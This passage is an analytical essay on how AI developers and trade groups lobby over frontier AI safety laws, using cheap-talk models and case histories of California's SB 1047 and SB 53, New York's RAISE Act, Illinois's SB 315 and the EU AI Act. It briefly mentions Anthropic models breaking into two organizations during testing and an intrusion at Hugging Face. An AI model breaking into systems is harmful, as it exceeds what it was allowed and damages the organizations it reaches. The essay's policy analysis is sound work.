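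Under a federal floor, the state could pass its audit law if it protected people better than the federal law. The state's audit would be public but yearly, while the federal audit would be more frequent and address a harder question, but its reports would go to officials. A judge might have to decide which audit protects people better, unless Congress had explicitly allowed states to add their own.

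## Does industry expertise make safety rules better?

Whether Congress or the states write the rules, someone has to supply the technical details, and developers argue that they should help. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers know things about frontier models that lawmakers don't.
2. Developers will share what they know.
3. Lawmakers can tell this information apart from advocacy.
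4. Therefore, lobbying by developers makes the rules better.

Developers know more than lawmakers about their own models. Whether they will share that knowledge honestly, and whether lawmakers can use it well, depends on how far the developers' interests differ from the public's and on whether anyone can check their claims.

### What only developers know

Some important facts exist only in developers' records. A developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model, while outsiders have to guess and, with the Claude models, have typically guessed too high. It also knows how the model behaved before release, what its own staff use it for, and what customers have tried to make it do. Without Anthropic's test logs, two of the organizations its models broke into might never have learned of the break-ins. Developers can also best estimate what a new duty would cost them and how long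 it would delay a release.

This knowledge is narrower than expertise on AI safety in general. Virologists know more than most AI engineers about what makes a virus dangerous, and intelligence officials know more about who might want one. Developers also have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept in return for faster progress, because that isn't a technical question. Investors and trade groups, such as a16z and CCIA, hold little of the private knowledge themselves, so when they lobby, the expertise argument applies only to the facts they pass on from developers.

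Developers also miss things in their own records, as Anthropic did with the April intrusion. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures cannot gather the scattered, changing information that finely tuned technology rules require. He also expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He therefore wants lawmakers to rely mostly on general law, such as the law of fraud and injury, and to write new rules rarely. His objection is reasonable for a statute that prescribes exact safeguards, but weaker for a duty to report incidents, which gives lawmakers some of the information he says they lack.

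### How much can a lawmaker believe?

Informational lobbying is influence gained by telling lawmakers things they do not know. The standard model of such advice comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In this model, an informed adviser sends a message to a decision-maker, whose action affects them both. The adviser gives up nothing by sending it, and the decision-maker can't check it. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) work through a simple case that is easy to adapt to a safety rule.

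Suppose the best strictness for a rule is a number from 0 to 1, with every number equally likely. The company knows the number, but the lawmaker does not. The lawmaker wants a rule of exactly that strictness, while the company wants one that is looser by *b*, which we set to 0.1. The lawmaker knows *b*. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the rule and their own ideal, so large misses hurt much more than small ones.

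The company can't credibly report the exact number. If the lawmaker believed whatever it said, a company that knew the best strictness was 0.7 would say 0.6. If the lawmaker corrected for this by adding 0.1 to every report, the company would say 0.5. The company can change its report to offset any correction the lawmaker uses.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the company says only whether the best strictness is below or above 0.7. If it says "below", the lawmaker picks 0.35, halfway between 0 and 0.7. If it says "above", the lawmaker picks 0.85, halfway between 0.7 and 1. The table shows what the company prefers in three cases.

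| Best strictness | Company's ideal | Distance from 0.35 | Distance from 0.85 | What the company says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | "Below 0.7" |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | "Above 0.7" |

When the best strictness is 0.7, the company's ideal of 0.6 is halfway between the two possible rules, so it doesn't care which message it sends. If the best strictness is lower than 0.7, the company prefers the rule at 0.35, and if it is higher, the company prefers the rule at 0.85, so it has no reason to lie.

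The dividing line has to be at the point *c* where the company is indifferent between the two rules the lawmaker might choose, *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. At that point, the company's ideal, *c* − *b*, equals the average of the two rules, so *c* = 0.5 + 2*b*, which is 0.7 when *b* is 0.1. If the line were at 0.5, the lawmaker would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and the company would sometimes lie. For example, a company that knew the best strictness was 0.55 would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so it would falsely say "below".

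As the company's interests diverge from the public's, the line moves up. When *b* reaches 0.25, the line reaches 1, and the company would say "below" whatever it knew. The lawmaker learns nothing and picks 0.5, as if nobody had lobbied. If *b* is smaller, the company can be more precise. At *b* = 0.05, for example, it can credibly divide the scale into three ranges, with lines at about 0.53 and 0.87.

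Without advice, the lawmaker would pick 0.5 and miss the best strictness by 0.25 on average. Even the two-part message reduces the average miss to 0.145. The company gains too, because it also dislikes rules that are badly wrong, and it would gain more if it could commit to telling the truth. This outcome is the best the two can reach in this setting, but it isn't the only possible one. A lawmaker who expects only noise can ignore every message, and the company then has no reason to send an informative one.

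"Above 0.7" is more informative than "below 0.7" because it narrows the possibilities to 30% of the scale rather than 70%. A lawmaker should therefore give more weight to a developer's admission that a strict rule is needed than to its plea for a looser one, unless the developer has another reason to want strictness, such as burdening a rival.

A lawmaker who cared only about the size of the error would do even better by letting the company choose the rule. The company would always choose a strictness 0.1 below the best one, or 0 if the best were below 0.1, so the rule would miss by about 0.095 on average. California does something similar when it lets each developer write its own safety framework. But the company's errors all make the rule too loose, so letting it choose is much worse if an overly loose rule could lead to mass deaths and an overly strict one only to some delay.

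Nobody can measure *b* for a real company, and it surely varies from one provision to another. A developer gains little by misleading lawmakers about an ambiguous definition, so lawmakers can usually trust a developer that points one out, as a16z did with SB 1047's treatment of modified models. But a developer could gain a great deal by exaggerating the harm from a rule that would delay its next release. Lawmakers therefore have more reason to believe developers about how to word a duty than about whether the duty should exist.

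Lawmakers can also ask questions on which the company has no stake. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who knows how good each of two products is and just wants to sell one of them. The buyer can believe the seller about which is better because the seller earns the same from either, and this advice raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. Similarly, a lawmaker could ask a developer which of two equally expensive tests would catch more dangerous models. The developer might oppose both tests and still have no reason to lie.

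### A second adviser

Lawmakers rarely hear from only one company, but hearing from more companies does not always help. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. They found that consulting the second expert never helps when both are biased in the same direction, but always helps when they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, the experts do not reveal everything they know if each speaks only once, though a longer debate with rebuttals can get them to do so.

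If every large developer wants a looser rule, a hearing with five of them may therefore teach lawmakers no more than a hearing with one. Adding a group that wants a stricter rule, such as Encode, could help more than adding a sixth company. But in the model both experts know the truth, while Encode has no access to a developer's test logs. It can point out bad reasoning and compare a company's claims with published research, but if a developer says that an unreleased AI model failed to help with a bioweapon, Encode can't check. A current or former employee might be able to, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers.

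### When someone can check the claim

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes the Crawford and Sobel approach from models in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. If a company can prove its claims, regulators can also learn from its silence.

Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 1, and a company that wants the loosest rule it can get can either prove which strictness is best or say nothing. If the lawmaker responds to silence with a rule of 0.5, every company whose best strictness is below 0.5 will prove it. Only companies above 0.5 stay silent, so the lawmaker should respond to silence with 0.75 instead. Then the companies between 0.5 and 0.75 come forward too. This repeats until lawmakers treat silence as an admission that the strictest rule is right, and no company gains by staying silent.

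This only works if the lawmaker knows that the company has the evidence. An honest developer may be silent because it never ran the test. Lawmakers often can't tell, and a developer that expects them to hold silence against it might skip a test that could embarrass it. A legal duty to run specified tests would remove that excuse. Penalties for false statements would also discourage lying, even if officials catch only some of the lies. SB 53 already forbids large frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but officials would still need access to a company's records to detect a careful lie.

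### Free labor for allies

These models assume that lobbyists are trying to change legislators' minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that lobbyists mostly do this. Earlier research had found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if their aim is to persuade legislators or buy votes.

Hall and Deardorff's explanation starts from legislators' limited time and staff. Legislators influence a bill by drafting it, negotiating amendments and finding allies, but they have to divide their effort among several issues, some of which matter more to them than others. A lobbyist who shares one of their causes can add to these resources by providing research, political intelligence and labor. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because it makes the legislator's own effort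 on that issue more productive.

Suppose an office has 30 staff hours a week and divides them equally between a broadband bill and an AI safety bill. A developer then offers an hour of its lawyers' time for each hour the staff spend on the AI bill. Each staff hour on that bill now produces twice as much work, so the legislator might move five hours to it from broadband. The AI bill would then get 40 hours of work, up from 15, and the broadband bill would get 10, even though the developer hasn't changed the legislator's views on either subject.

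This kind of help can improve a law, since an office with few technical staff may write a much better bill with help from a developer's engineers. Groups with little money for campaigns can also provide it. Hall and Deardorff note that legislators often seek out think tanks and public interest groups that make no campaign contributions. The nonprofits that worked on SB 53 with Senator Wiener helped him in this way.

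But legislative subsidy weakens the expertise argument in two ways. If lobbyists mainly help their allies, their knowledge may not reach the undecided legislators who need it most. Legislators also have less reason to check a finished clause for advocacy when it comes from an ally. An office without a preemption specialist could easily have adopted Anthropic's entire draft federal bill, including its imprecise preemption clause.

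The subsidies can also distort what legislators work on. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias on the law professor Lawrence Lessig's argument that, because only some causes attract this help, legislators spend more of their time on the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests share. This can happen without bribery. A legislator who sincerely favors both uniform AI rules and outside audits might find plenty of free help with the rules but very little with the audits.

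### What companies put in writing

Most lobbying leaves few public records, but federal rulemaking is an exception. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it issues a final version. Agencies also request comments before proposing a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to study what evidence companies and others give regulators about AI.

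The researchers searched federal records and chose 40 dockets, the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information, from ten agencies. Each docket was closely related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed appended material, unreadable files and near-identical campaign letters. That left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses.

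An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted citations and the sentences containing them. The researchers checked its results against 101 comments they had labeled by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citation material they had marked, and about a fifth of what it extracted did not match their labels. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites, using web addresses, academic databases and, for the hardest cases, Claude Opus 5. They checked 623 of Claude's classifications and found that 620 were correct.

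Businesses cited less evidence than any other type of organization. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources and a university nearly ten. The table shows each group's citation rate for each kind of source as a multiple of the rate for businesses, in comments of equal length. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
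|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |

(The paper's text and chart differ slightly on some of these ratios, and one of its statistical tables lists 26 dockets instead of 40.)

Individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses. Businesses cited mostly websites, and cited research articles about a sixth as often as websites. Trade groups cited far more law than businesses did, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to their trade groups.

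Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. About half of the business comments contained at least one self-citation. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, made 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64% were preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities. Preprints are common in AI research, and they made up 42% of the research cited across all commenters.

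The researchers conclude that public comments alone provide little support for the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with superior information. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen a regulator's choices and businesses as "issue advocates" who narrow them. The data do not fully support those labels. A group can cite fifty papers that all favor its side, and the researchers concede that they did not record which policies the comments supported or how the commenters used each source.

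Citations are also a poor measure of the knowledge that matters most to the expertise argument. A developer describing an unpublished test of its own model may have nothing to cite, yet that description could be the most useful paragraph in the docket. A website citation sounds weak but might lead to a detailed technical report. The study covers businesses of every kind, so its results may not hold for frontier developers.

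The study also can't show what companies tell officials in private. A company might file a thin public comment because it has little evidence or because it has already explained its position in a meeting, and the comment would look the same either way. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has great advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. Their data also concern federal agencies, whereas the frontier safety laws so far have come from state legislatures, which don't have to collect and answer written evidence in the same way. The study does show that businesses often support their public claims with less outside evidence than their critics do, even though the industry calls for evidence-based policy.

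### Influence by volume

Too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that participants in US rulemaking have a strong incentive to submit more than anyone can absorb. Agencies must consider the comments they receive, and a company can later challenge a rule in court over any serious point the agency ignored, so it gains by raising every point it can. Wagner notes that administrative law does nothing to limit the flow of information or to ensure that other participants can keep up. She calls the result information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision by submitting excessive technical material, even if all of it is true.

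Suppose 20 companies each submit 300 pages on a proposed audit rule. Three officials who each read 40 pages a day would need 50 working days to get through all 6,000 pages. A nonprofit with one analyst reading at the same pace would need 150, and the comment period would probably end first. The officials would then hear no reply to most of the companies' claims, so they would lose the benefit of hearing from advisers with opposing biases. Officials and nonprofits can now use AI models to read submissions much faster, but companies can also use them to write submissions faster.

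The main comparison by Tran and colleagues is not a good test of this theory, though they present their results as evidence on it. They compared comments of equal length, and length is a large part of what Wagner worries about. They also left out appended reports, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so flooding the agency with attachments can't have been common. A better test would compare how many pages each side submitted and how many of them the agency could realistically have examined.

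### Do the comments change the rules?

Early studies found little sign that businesses had unusual influence over federal rules, but later studies with better data found evidence of it. Tran and colleagues cite Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), one of several studies finding that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on the final text. Groups with fewer resources often fail to get the changes they want. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examined a random sample of 182 rulemakings and found that community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to succeed. Change was more likely when public interest lawyers raised the same concerns.

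A newer study, Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), suggests that comments are less powerful. Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, he found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies did this to build a record they could defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

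Love's finding is compatible with strong business influence. If a third of the citations did come with a change, businesses could still have won more than their share of the changes. They may also have shaped the first draft, leaving them little to ask for in their comments. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin 2025) describes research showing that organized interests have extensive influence both before and during the formal comment period, and that their very long comments seem intended to prepare for later lawsuits. Companies can also reach an agency through Congress. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists supply the labor that lets sympathetic legislators challenge an agency's decisions.

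None of these studies measures whether the changes made the rules better. An agency might follow a company's advice because the company was right or because the agency feared a lawsuit, and the final text could be the same. *When Will They Listen?*, from the Mercatus Center, which is generally skeptical of regulation, offers a clue by separating requests by type. On rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. That is roughly what one would expect if agencies are judging the requests sensibly, because a commenter has little to gain by lying about an unclear sentence.

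## What has lobbying changed in actual laws?

Studies of many rules can show how often officials side with companies, but not whether lobbying changed a particular law. Finding that out requires comparing successive versions of a bill with the letters lawmakers received between them.

A change that suits companies may have causes other than lobbying. Four questions help show whether lobbying made a difference. Who asked for the change, and did they ask before it appeared? How closely does the new text match the request? Did people with no commercial stake want the same thing? What would have happened if nobody had asked?

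A close match between a company's request and a bill's text is stronger evidence of influence than a change in the direction the company wanted. Almost every company would like lower fines, so a lower fine doesn't show which company influenced the bill. If a company proposes an unusual figure and the same figure appears in the bill three weeks later, coincidence is much less likely. Refused requests should be counted too, because anyone who counts only the successes will conclude that lobbying always works.

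It is rarely clear what would have happened without a concession. If a governor would have vetoed the stricter bill, the concession may have given the public a law it would not otherwise have had, but it was simply a loss if the stricter bill would have become law anyway.

Some changes make a duty clearer or easier to carry out, while others weaken it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a developer that does only what the law requires could do less to protect the public after the change.

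### SB 1047 in the summer of 2024

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. Senator Wiener amended the bill on August 15. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amendments. It draws on Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which is a summary from the bill's supporters, and on the letter that Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Newsom on August 21.

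| Anthropic's request | Bill after August 15 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state agency | Dropped, but its main tasks went to an existing agency, and the board overseeing them grew from five members to nine | Partly met |
| Before any harm, act only against imminent dangers and against developers that have no safety protocol, ignore it or misdescribe it | Fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk; the attorney general can still seek court orders earlier | Mostly met |
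| Make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging whether it took reasonable care | Added | Met |
| Treat a modified model as new only if the changes cost at least $10 million, or 10% of the original cost if that is more | $10 million threshold | Mostly met |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Removed | Met |
| Remove a rule on uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Removed | Met |
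| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Unchanged | Refused |
| Remove identity checks on large customers of cloud providers | Unchanged | Refused |

Anthropic judged the new text to be halfway between the original bill and its own version. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's influence, and the $10 million figure is hard to explain by chance. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, attributes the amendments to "industry advice". But a16z had also complained about perjury and modified models, and Calvin attributes the objection to uniform pricing to both start-ups and larger companies.

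Several of these changes fixed flaws in the bill. The original version required developers to specify their tests before training began, although training can last months and nobody can plan every test for a model that doesn't exist yet. The amended bill instead required a record of the tests before release. Removing the uniform pricing requirement did not reduce safety, since it had little to do with catastrophes.

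The limit on fines weakened the bill by letting a developer that never wrote a protocol avoid a fine until something went wrong or was about to. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act against such a developer before that point, so legislators seem to have conceded more here than the company asked. They also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", which is easier to meet.

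One request led to more public disclosure. The original bill required developers to file their protocols with the new agency. Anthropic proposed that developers publish them instead, with redactions, and the amended bill required this.

OpenAI wrote to Wiener six days after the amendments and proposed no changes to the text. It mainly objected to a state regulating national security risks at all, which no amendment could have fixed. It suggested that states work on issues like deepfakes, biased hiring and data centers. OpenAI also thanked Wiener's staff for months of discussions, so it may have made more specific requests in private.

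The concessions didn't reduce the opposition. In an August 19 letter, House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems with the bill's design. The state Senate had passed the stricter version 32 to 1 in May and passed the milder one 30 to 9.

### What the veto message explains

On September 29, Newsom vetoed the bill, as the companies opposing it had wanted, but not for OpenAI's reason. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with those who thought California had no role in national security risks, and wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it lacked an empirical basis and ignored whether a model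 was being used in a high-risk setting.

Some trade groups had made the same point about smaller models. A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA later said the complaint was consistent with its position on SB 1047, in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced.

This was probably not Newsom's main reason. A year later he signed SB 53, whose revenue threshold leaves out more small developers than SB 1047 would have. He could reply that people expect less protection from a disclosure law, so it is less likely to give them false comfort. But a simpler explanation is that he thought SB 1047 put too heavy a burden on the companies it covered.

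Companies asked Newsom to veto the bill and he did, but Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from his own party had asked for the same thing. The August 15 amendments are therefore much better evidence of industry influence than the veto.

### An audit duty that lasted seven weeks

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by three academics and policy experts. Its report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment. Wiener based SB 53 on the report but at first left out compulsory audits. On July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee added them, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The committee acted despite objections from technology groups, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

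By September 5, legislators had removed the audit requirement from the bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the September changes narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and they also listed a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, although the staff did not say which opponents had asked for which changes. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) requested records of Wiener's contacts with industry, but he did not respond and the Legislature declined to release them.

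But the trade coalition's requests are public. The table compares its July letter with the bill before and after the September changes. "Model cards" are the documents developers already publish with new models.

| Subject | July text | Coalition's request | September text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of risk | Separate, overlapping terms | Unify them | Two of the terms merged | Repair |
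| Information already public elsewhere | Not exempt | Exempt it | Exempt | Repair |
| Report on each new model | Detailed report | Accept model cards | Shorter report; model cards accepted | Partly repair, partly weaker |
| Safety plan | Describe measures "in specific detail" | Require less detail | Describe the company's approach | Weaker |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | No unchecked power for the attorney general | A state department advises; legislators decide | Weaker |
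| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Do not define them as employees | Not protected | Weaker |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Remove vague triggers for reports | Reportable only if someone dies or is hurt | Weaker |
| Time to correct a violation | None | At least 60 days | None | Refused |
| Smaller developers of risky models | Most exempt | Judge by risk, not size | More of them exempt | Opposite of request |

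The coalition got much of what it wanted, but the new revenue threshold went against its stated position. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the coalition was arguing that small developers could be dangerous too.

The trade groups worried that calling contractors "employees" could cause legal confusion later, so the coalition's letter suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both. Legislators went further and removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower section altogether, as Anthropic had asked them to do in SB 1047 the year before. The section therefore doesn't protect outside testers and auditors, who are well placed to notice a danger.

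The September edits to incident reporting may have mattered most. In the July text, losing control of a model was a reportable incident if it caused death, injury or financial damage. Legislators deleted financial damage. Had they kept it, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because an intrusion nearly always costs the victim money. The coalition had called the reporting rules vague and unworkable, but its letter did not ask to limit them to incidents that caused death or injury. It is not publicly known who proposed that limit.

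The coalition could not have asked in its July letter for the audits to be removed, because the version it was responding to did not yet include them. The staff's explanation is therefore the main evidence that industry objections caused the removal.

It is unclear whether the audits could have survived. The state Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to 0, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), so a veto was probably a bigger risk than a failed vote. Newsom seems unlikely to have vetoed the bill over the audits alone, since they would not have begun until 2030 and his own working group favored independent assessment. He might have vetoed a bill that also kept the $10 million fine and the broader reporting duties.

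Anthropic endorsed the narrower bill. The coalition still opposed it unless legislators made further changes, and now complained that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

### New York's rewrite

While drafting the RAISE Act, Alex Bores gave the leading developers a draft in autumn 2024 and another that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said that some developers offered very substantive comments, while venture capital groups in California declined to suggest edits and later spent money to kill the bill.

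New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor can demand changes to a bill after it passes, which lawmakers then enact the following year. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) describes how two trade groups, NetChoice and the a16z-backed American Innovators Network, pressed Governor Hochul to reject the bill during this period. In early December, she crossed out the entire text and replaced it with that of California's SB 53, almost word for word, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*.

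Lawmakers won some provisions back in the negotiations that followed. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 on the condition that they amend it, and the amended law followed on March 27, 2026. The table draws on Lapowsky, Cooley and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

| | Passed in June 2025 | Governor's draft, December 2025 | Enacted in March 2026 |
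|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
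| Safety plan | Protections that would appropriately reduce the risk, many of them described in detail | The company's approach to risks | How the company handles risks, in detail |
| Models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered | Not covered as such | Not covered as such |

The largest concession was dropping the ban on dangerous releases. The June bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if the developer's own tests revealed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enacted law allows the release, provided that the developer's published report and safety framework do not mislead anyone and the release doesn't break the framework. Lawmakers could have defined "unreasonable", which opponents could fairly call vague, instead of deleting the ban.

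The new test for coverage leaves out rich laboratories that have no revenue. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to be training large models. The June bill would have covered the company once it had spent enough on training.

The rewrite also made New York's law stricter in a few respects. It lowered the harm threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50, and it added reports on new models, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and registration with the state. Cooley lists a yearly audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions the amendment removed. The news reports on Hochul's draft don't mention the removal of either, so both may have been dropped before the legislature passed the bill.

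Much of the evidence points to industry influence. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies and start-ups had urged that the bill be more like SB 53. Hochul proposed nearly the exact text of SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Bores, told the San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations.

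Hochul may also have had her own reason to match California's law. President Trump was about to sign his order against state AI laws, and matching laws would be harder to attack as a patchwork.

Two people who had read Hochul's draft told Lapowsky that it went beyond what Tech:NYC, New York's own technology lobby, had asked for. Tech:NYC had preferred some of the original wording. Both sources were anonymous and disliked the draft, and Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources were right, the local lobby did not dictate the rewrite, although national companies and investors may have pushed for it. One of the two guessed that the super PAC attacking Bores had frightened Hochul. Her spokesperson said campaign donations have no effect on her decisions.

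Hochul's choice also brought the results of earlier lobbying in California into New York law. The June bill had required companies to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt, and Gounardes's office told the San Francisco Public Press that this was deliberate. Copying California's definition removed that early warning, even if nobody in Albany had asked for that. Illinois adopted the same definition in 2026, so an edit California legislators made in September 2025 now limits incident reports in three states.

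### How Illinois kept its audits

In May 2026 the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits starting in 2028, two years before California's abandoned audit requirement would have taken effect. Transformer reported that the American Innovators Network and other trade groups opposed the bill, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Governor Pritzker signed it in July.

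The trade groups asked legislators to stop the bill and failed. Support from the two companies may have helped the bill, because legislators would have found it hard to believe that audits were unworkable when two of the best-known developers had accepted them. But the bill might have passed without either company, since safety groups such as the Secure AI Project also wanted audits and the vote was unanimous.

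The political situation had also changed since California dropped its audit requirement. New York had acted and newer models had found thousands of serious software flaws, while Congress still had not passed a law. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability only weeks before it supported SB 315, so it was not campaigning consistently for stricter rules.

If frontier developers could accept a yearly check in Illinois in 2028 on whether they follow their own frameworks, the same kind of check was probably not too burdensome for California in 2030. California's legislators may have given up more than the largest companies would have insisted on.

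### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers then considered treating such models as "high-risk", which would have imposed heavy requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight.

OpenAI opposed this in a paper it sent to EU officials in 2022, which Time published in June 2023. The company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and gave them their own duties instead. This matched OpenAI's request, but Google and Microsoft had argued for much the same thing. There is also a respectable argument for the change, since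 a model that helps with both poetry and hiring doesn't fit easily into categories based on use.

Governments posed a more serious challenge in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies developing these models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The AI startups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules, and Mistral's advisers included a former French digital minister. The three governments also had their own interest in helping European companies catch up with American ones, which makes it very hard to say how much the lobbying added.

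They got only part of what they wanted. The final deal of December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. It added stricter duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

### After a law passes

The AI Act left many details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gave companies another chance to shape the rules. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is a convenient way for developers to show that they comply with the act, but those that don't sign must still obey the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

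That same month, executives of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the act for two years. The Commission at first ruled out a pause. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Lobbying is a plausible cause, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The proposal did not postpone the basic duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and which the Commission can enforce from August 2026.

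American companies have similar opportunities. When New York's new AI office writes further reporting rules, companies can seek less demanding ones, and safety groups can try to recover some of what they lost in 2025. California's Department of Technology must consult industry, academics, open-source developers and other government bodies before recommending whether to change SB 53's definitions.

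## Do money and access decide what passes?

Companies trying to influence these laws are spending record amounts on lobbying and elections. The published figures measure different things, and some of the largest are for money promised rather than spent.

### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. For July to September 2026, Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Adding the first-half figures from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives nine-month totals of $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI. Older technology companies spend more. In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, according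 to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at $7.5 million. The amounts the three companies reported add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a tax-code definition of lobbying while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. That difference makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't clearly explain the gap between the totals.

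These reports cover every subject a company raises. OpenAI's latest one includes copyright as well as safety oversight, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic figures cover only federal lobbying, so they leave out whatever the companies spent on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The sums are also small for such companies. Anthropic's nine-month total is about 0.01% of its annualized revenue in May, so it could spend far more if it thought that would help.

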